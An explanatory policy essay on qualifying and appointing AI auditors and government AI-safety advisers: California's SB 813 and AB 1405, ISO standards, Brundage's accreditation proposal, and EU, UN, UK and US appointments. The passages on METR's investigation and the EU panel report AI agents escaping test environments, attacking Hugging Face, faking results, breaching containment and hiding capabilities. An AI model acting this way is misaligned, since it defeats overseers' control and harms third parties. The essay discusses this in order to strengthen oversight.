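The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813. In a letter two weeks before the governor signed it, BSA (2026) called the bill premature, because California didn't generally require companies to have their AI audited and hadn't decided which uses of AI needed an audit. It also objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications. Applicants didn't need a certain amount of experience, a record of successful audits, an accreditation, or independently validated methods. Customers and courts might still trust an auditor because the state had given it a title.

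The California Chamber of Commerce criticized AB 1405 on similar grounds. Its witness, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. In an earlier letter, the chamber and three technology trade groups wrote that auditors need certification to confirm their expertise, and that the supply of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent".

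These groups represent companies that might be audited, and BSA would rather companies assess their own risks. But the groups describe the laws accurately. AB 1405 sets no minimum qualifications for registering, and SB 813 leaves an agency to set them.

The critics' two complaints are harder to accept together. If the field is too young for anyone to know what a good auditor looks like, the legislature could not have written sound minimum qualifications into the bill. A law that required a record of auditing frontier models would also have limited the work to the few firms that have one. So the critics are in effect recommending that the legislature wait.

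Supporters thought waiting would make things worse. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote that there were "no reliable standards for who is qualified" to test advanced AI, and that this would become harder to defend as systems improved. It liked that the bill then left the technical details to a standing commission that could update them. The chamber had objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. Legislators removed the commission in August and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, which will need to find the same expertise.

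The committee's staff took the trade groups' letter as a possible sign that bills requiring audits had kept failing in California mainly because the state had no framework for deciding who could do the audits. On that view, the lack of standards is a reason to pass the bill.

Supporters also have some evidence that a law can create auditors. BSA warned in 2025 that AI auditing lacked standards, rules of conduct and resources. The committee answered that many AI audit firms already existed, largely because New York City had passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools. But the number of firms doesn't show how good they are, and an audit under the New York law mostly compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. That is much easier than finding out whether a frontier model is hiding what it can do.

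I worry less than BSA does about the timing of SB 813. The National Research Council wanted cybersecurity to be a settled occupation before anyone professionalised it. AI auditing isn't settled in that sense, but a voluntary title doesn't stop anyone from working. The bigger risk is that people will trust the title too much. The agency could reduce that risk by publishing what each IVO had to do to earn the title.

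### Certifying a management system

BSA wanted California to build on international standards and accreditation. The most relevant existing standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and it works through a chain of checks:

1. A national accreditation service, such as Britain's UKAS, checks a certification body against ISO/IEC 42006 and a more general standard for such bodies.
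2. The certification body sends a team to audit a company's management of AI.
3. If the company meets ISO/IEC 42001, the body gives it a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification body to show that its teams understand both AI and management systems, and to allow enough time for each audit. Neither California law yet requires this much of an auditor. But the competence the standard requires is for auditing management systems.

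Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help a novice culture a virus. Management-system auditors would ask whether the company had assessed this risk, who was responsible, and whether anyone followed up on the results. A team testing the model would try to find out whether it helps. If the company's own test used clumsy prompts that drew out only half of the model's ability, the auditors could still find every record in order, and the company could keep its certificate.

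The accreditation of testing laboratories is a closer comparison. Under another international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory has to show that its methods give valid results. One common way is a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers with each other, and sometimes with a known value. An organiser could test AI auditors the same way, by training a model to have a hidden dangerous ability, giving it to several firms, and seeing which of them find the ability.

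### What the personal certificates examine

Individuals can earn certificates in auditing or governing AI. Two of the best known come from associations that already certified people in related fields. The examination details below are as of 2025.

| | ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | IAPP's AI Governance Professional (AIGP) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take it | People who already hold an audit or accounting qualification, such as CISA | Anyone |
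| Format | 90 multiple-choice questions | 100 multiple-choice questions |
| Subjects | Governance and risk (about a third); AI operations, including data, testing and incident response (nearly half); audit tools and techniques | How AI works; laws and standards; governing the development of AI; governing its use |

An AAIA holder should have the usual audit skills, and someone with the AIGP should know which laws apply to a product and what a sound approval process looks like. Both would be useful on an Illinois audit, which must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls.

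Neither examination requires candidates to work with a model. Someone could pass both without having run an evaluation, so they resemble the CISA more than the OSCP. On California's registry, however, certificates will look more like proof of skill than anything else listed. Clients who don't know what the examinations cover may choose the auditor who lists the most certificates, and AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to check that those lists are accurate.

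### Accrediting people for frontier audits

The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose would more closely match the work of auditing AI. It would include specialist endorsements, because an audit of a frontier model can require knowledge that no general certificate could cover. In an audit of biological risk, for example, an accredited lead auditor might bring in a microbiologist to judge the experiments and a security firm to check whether outsiders could steal the model. The lead auditor would coordinate them and take responsibility for the whole report. She would also need to see the security firm's findings, even if the company had hired that firm separately, so that no risk went unexamined.

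They admit this arrangement has a loophole. A fully independent lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who has close ties to the company and does all the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings gives her a reason to check them, but she can check only the parts she understands.

The "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, and the government would have final approval of its standards. The PCAOB inspects finished audits, and the three state laws don't provide for similar inspections. Brundage and colleagues hope that a private body with public backing could update its rules as fast as the industry changes, which a legislature can't do.

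They also want to limit how much an audit firm earns from any single client. In other industries, regulators often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Staying below those levels would be hard in frontier AI. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord would get an average of about 17% of its fees from each. A firm that earned $600,000 a year from one developer would need $6 million in total annual fees to stay within 10%. Brundage and colleagues think the limit for AI may have to be higher.

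A long waiting period for people who have recently left an AI company would keep them from biasing an audit in their old employer's favour, but it would also exclude some of the people who know the most. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them join audits as subcontractors with a narrow technical job, and also want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

Despite these limits, all three state laws still let the audited company pay its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026.

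The proposal also has interested parties behind it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test frontier models and might apply for accreditation, helped write it. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs an institute called AVERI that promotes these audits. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). People who do the work are the right people to ask what it requires, but if they also write the entry rules, they may end up describing themselves, much as the entry requirements for ethics consultants described the people already in the job. It would help to have a few examiners from aviation or laboratory testing involved in writing the rules.

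### A standard for the contract

AEF-1 is a narrower, existing standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models, recommends it as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, its rules include a ban on payment that depends on the results. Evaluators must also disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and must be free to choose their own methods even if the developer prefers others.

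Such terms protect good evaluators. Until recently, each evaluator negotiated its own confidential contract, and some companies didn't disclose who had tested their models, so a developer could quietly choose whoever accepted the least access. That becomes harder if most evaluators insist on the same terms. But an evaluator could follow all of these rules and still not know how to test a model, so a board can't treat compliance as evidence of skill.

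### METR's investigation of OpenAI

A technically respected investigator can still depend on the company it investigates. In July 2026, for example, several AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and supplied about $400,000 of credits for the work.

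The rules described above would probably allow this arrangement. The credits didn't give METR a stake in OpenAI, so the Illinois ban on financial interests doesn't seem to apply. SB 813 lets an IVO accept much more than credits, since the IVO can charge the company a market fee. A 10% limit on income from one client would not be a problem for any organisation that receives more than $4 million a year. AEF-1 would require METR to disclose possible conflicts of interest, which helps readers judge the report but doesn't give METR another source of credits.

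Without OpenAI's help, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less. OpenAI also controlled the models and the internal records, and it can decide whether to ask METR again. This doesn't mean that METR softened its findings. Soon afterwards it publicly asked for more than companies usually grant, which an investigator that mainly wanted to please its host would not do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped their test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of serious cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

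A legislature could make investigators less dependent on developers by requiring a developer to give the same credits and access to any qualified investigator a regulator picks. METR would then owe OpenAI nothing for the credits and access, and OpenAI couldn't withhold them after an unwelcome report.

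## How governments choose AI safety officials and scientific advisers

A regulator needs its own experts to choose AI investigators or judge their findings. Governments have recruited these experts in different ways. The European Union advertised 60 places on an advisory panel and published the selection criteria. California's governor named four advisers in a press release.

| Post | Qualifications published | Open to applicants? | Who chose |
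|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel (60 members) | Doctorate or equivalent experience; "proven scientific impact"; expertise in at least one of eight areas | Yes | European Commission |
| UN scientific panel (40 members) | "Outstanding expertise" in AI or a related field | Yes | Secretary-General proposed, General Assembly appointed |
| Vice-chair, UK AI Security Institute | None with the announcement | No sign of it | British government |
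| Director, US AI testing centre | None with the announcement | No sign of it | Commerce Department |
| California's advisers (4) | None with the announcement | No sign of it | Governor |

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created the scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A majority of the panel can issue a formal alert that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The office can then demand documents, test the model and ask the developer for changes. A member with the support of a third of the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the office may refuse.

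Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to have up-to-date expertise, to be independent of AI developers, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds that at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these 30 countries gets between one and three places, as long as someone qualified applies. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the gender with fewer members on the panel.

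The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists eight areas of expertise, including testing what models can do, preventing the theft of models, and misuse by people who want to build weapons. Applicants had until September 2025 to send a letter of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests. They did not have to sit a test or show that they had found a fault in an evaluation.

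The Commission did not explain in the call how it would measure "scientific impact" or rank people who met the minimum requirements. This gives reputation a lot of weight and favours people who publish over auditors whose best reports are confidential.

The European Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Most work in academia. The members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, as well as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Miles Brundage, who wants a new accreditation body for AI auditors. A former Slovenian minister and a former member of Iceland's parliament also have seats.

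The European Commission's list includes at least one member from each of the 27 EU countries. Of the 60 members, 11 come from outside the EU and its three partner countries, where the maximum is 12. Germany, France and five other countries reached the limit of three members each, so a fourth German could not have joined, however well qualified. The benefit is that every country where the law applies has someone who can explain the panel's advice there.

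The Commission limited how many members could share a nationality but not how many could share an employer. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of one of its research centres joined the panel. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a current member. The centre studies the future of AI, so it is a natural place to look for experts, but five people who have worked together may not offer five independent opinions.

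### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel has no power over companies. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* lists a much wider range of subjects than the EU's call, from robotics and drug discovery to misinformation and international law. Applicants filled in a form and sent a CV of up to three pages. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation.

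More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one in 65 got a place. "Outstanding expertise" alone can't narrow a field that far. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credits an independent review by the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO, but gives no scores or rankings. The published criteria also include an interdisciplinary perspective, a balance of regions and genders, and "due consideration" for government nominees.

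The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. The United States voted no because it thought the UN was exceeding its mandate, not because it doubted the members' skill. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, who its representative said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. But countries voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject that nominee alone, and it abstained.

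The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Ressa probably couldn't tell whether a developer had tested its model properly for biological risks, but she doesn't need to, because the panel summarises research for governments and doesn't check companies' work. Choosing her would be harder to defend for a body that decides whether a model is safe to release.

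### How pay and conflict rules narrow the choice

The UN does not pay members of its panel. The EU pays its panel members only when it appoints them as lead author or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. Its other members can claim travel costs. Unpaid work is harder to afford for a self-employed auditor, who loses a day's income for every day she gives, than for a professor with a salary.

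The EU panel's strongest power is that its members can prepare an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative. As the regulation is written, however, the Commission doesn't seem to have to pay them for this work, even though it is the task most likely to annoy a large company.

Conflict-of-interest rules narrow the field further. EU panel members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one when they apply or during their two-year term. Suppose 100 people have recently led tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models, of whom 60 work for developers and another 20 have contracts with developers. The rule would leave 20 candidates, before accounting for nationality or willingness to serve.

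Past ties don't disqualify anyone, but members declare their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research support from the previous five years, including money paid to their institutions, and the Commission publishes the declarations. So Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, can advise the office that supervises OpenAI. The ban on contracts applies to the member personally. Hobbhahn's organisation has tested models for AI developers, and readers have to check his declaration for details of that work.

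The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted a stricter rule. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), its letter to the Commission, said that AI companies had spent years funding universities and think tanks, and that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they can't be managed. The ICCL expected the Commission to find enough impartial academics easily, but its letter also quotes an American official who thought truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in many fields. If he was right about AI too, the Commission would have struggled to find 60 with the right skills.

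As a fallback, ICCL suggested putting experts with conflicts on the AI Act's separate advisory forum, where they could share what they know without helping to enforce the law. The Commission can get part of the same benefit by keeping a member away from cases that involve her former employer, and the regulation requires it to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks. Outsiders can check whether it does so, at least when it publishes who worked on an opinion.

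### Appointments in Britain and California

In September 2026 the British government made Jade Leung vice-chair of its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and security adviser to its AI taskforce. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, but stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to set up the institute and build its research. Before joining the government, she worked on AI governance at OpenAI.

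The announcement lists no requirements, but officials had seen Leung do closely related work, which is better evidence than a CV or a famous name. But only insiders have that evidence. The public can see that the institute grew while she was there, but not which decisions she made or whether they were good.

Governor Gavin Newsom named California's four advisers on the same day, 23 September. They are helping the state to decide whether AI companies should have independent checkers on their premises and an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models. (The rules for designating the state's auditors are a separate task.) *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) gives their backgrounds:

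- Jason Goldman led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years, and later became the White House's first chief digital officer.
- Gillian Hadfield studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University.
- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, was acting director of the White House science office.
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

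Three of the four have worked in the federal government, so they should know which rules an agency can enforce. None is known mainly for testing frontier models, which matters little for deciding who should pay an independent checker but a good deal more for the kill switch. Goldman said one of the hardest questions is whether a model can be reliably shut down, and the group will need engineers to answer it.

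### The American institute

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its best-known appointment dispute was over Paul Christiano. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that the department planned to hire him and that some staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign. Its anonymous sources feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. In April the department made him head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models.

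The department cited his research on training models with human feedback and the testing group he had started, which became METR. Very few people in 2024 had done work closer to the job. His critics objected to the community that respected this work, because its members share funders, friends and an unusually high estimate of the danger.

The critics' worry was reasonable, but it is hard to turn into a rule. The EU's declaration form covers jobs, money and investments, but not how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. A rule that disqualified people for believing AI is very dangerous should also disqualify those who believe it is harmless, which would leave few experts. An agency can protect itself better by publishing its test methods and letting a laboratory whose staff hold different views repeat the tests.

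A candidate's past counted against him again in 2026. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the institute, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had published research on recovering correct answers from a language model even when its output is false. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing his paperwork. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

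*Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that, according to the Washington Post's sources, officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. It is reasonable to examine whether a former employee of a company that the centre tests would be too lenient with it. But if the sources are right, officials objected to Burns because of the dispute, which has no bearing on whether he would have been too lenient with Anthropic.

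Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A Commerce spokesman praised his "scientific leadership" and called him the next director. He resigned in July after three months, and an official then told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, became acting director. He is a mechanical engineer and former dean at Purdue University, and NIST is his first federal post, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). Much of his research was on a microscope that measures surfaces at the scale of atoms. He presumably knows a lot about judging whether a measurement can be trusted, but less about AI models.

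In four months the department picked an AI safety researcher, a manager of government science and a mechanical engineer for the same job. Each choice can be defended, but it is hard to see what qualification the three men share. If the department had published its requirements in April, outsiders could at least have asked which of them met those requirements.

In November the centre still had no permanent director. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials said its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics shape the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more money and attention. The centre gets $10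 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. That pays for 40 people if each costs $250,000, including computing and overheads. Even an ideal director would have trouble with so few staff and so little security.

### One scientist in several seats

Bengio belongs to the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel, according to both bodies' own records. He has also held several roles for the British and Canadian governments. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) asks whether anyone has checked how these roles affect one another, focusing on Britain.

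Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. According to Kahl, the government gave notice in April 2025 of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. No other organisation could compete for it. The government chose Mila because it could hire the staff to research and draft the report under Bengio's direction. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but have not published the assessment.

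In July 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute. By February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, which can receive up to £697,756 over 21 months. Kahl, citing a minister's answer in the House of Lords, says that the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio, and that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants.

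That answers the most serious suspicion, but not all of them. An adviser who helps decide which subjects a fund supports can make his own project more likely to win, even if he never sees the applications. The fund published its first call on the day it announced the board, so the board's members could have shaped the call only if officials had consulted them earlier. The minister didn't say whether any member had declared an interest or withdrawn from a discussion. Kahl says these are questions for the institutions, not accusations against Bengio.

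The case for appointing him anyway is strong. A report for many governments needs a chair they will all take seriously, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Someone of his standing can also tell a minister something unwelcome without worrying about his next job. Limiting each expert to one post would leave several of these bodies with their second or third choice.

Bengio also has less power as one of 60 members of the EU panel than he had as chair of the safety report. On the panel, he has one vote and can help issue an alert only if 30 other members agree. As chair, he had authority over the report's scope and choice of writers. If governments want to avoid depending on one person's judgement, they should worry most about posts like the chair's.

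Kahl also suggests that each appointment may lead to the next. When Britain made Bengio chair of the report, its announcement cited his seat on a UN advisory board as one of his credentials. Outsiders can't tell whether the later bodies each examined his work or mainly copied the earlier ones. If they mainly copied, their choices add little evidence that he is qualified.

Kahl asks only that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they affect the job it is giving them. He doesn't want a global supervisor of expert appointments. The Alignment Project could follow his proposal by publishing what its advisers declared and which discussions they missed. It could also stop advisers from applying for grants, but then it would have to choose between taking Bengio's advice and funding his research.

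### Research skill and regulatory experience

The EU asked its applicants for scientific impact but not for experience of enforcing rules. That omission matters less because the AI Office has its own enforcement staff. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after a special meeting in October 2026, panel members worked with the office by contributing questions to its requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their restraints. The companies had to describe, among other things, every case in which a model had breached containment.

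Writing a good question of this kind takes both research knowledge and experience investigating companies. A researcher would know that a model that quietly uses a password it found in a file may be showing the same tendency as one that escapes dramatically, and that both can count as breaches. Without that knowledge, the office might ask about the wrong events. An experienced investigator would define "breach" in writing, set the dates it covers, and ask for the underlying logs as well as a summary, which makes it harder for a company to answer truthfully while leaving out the case that mattered.
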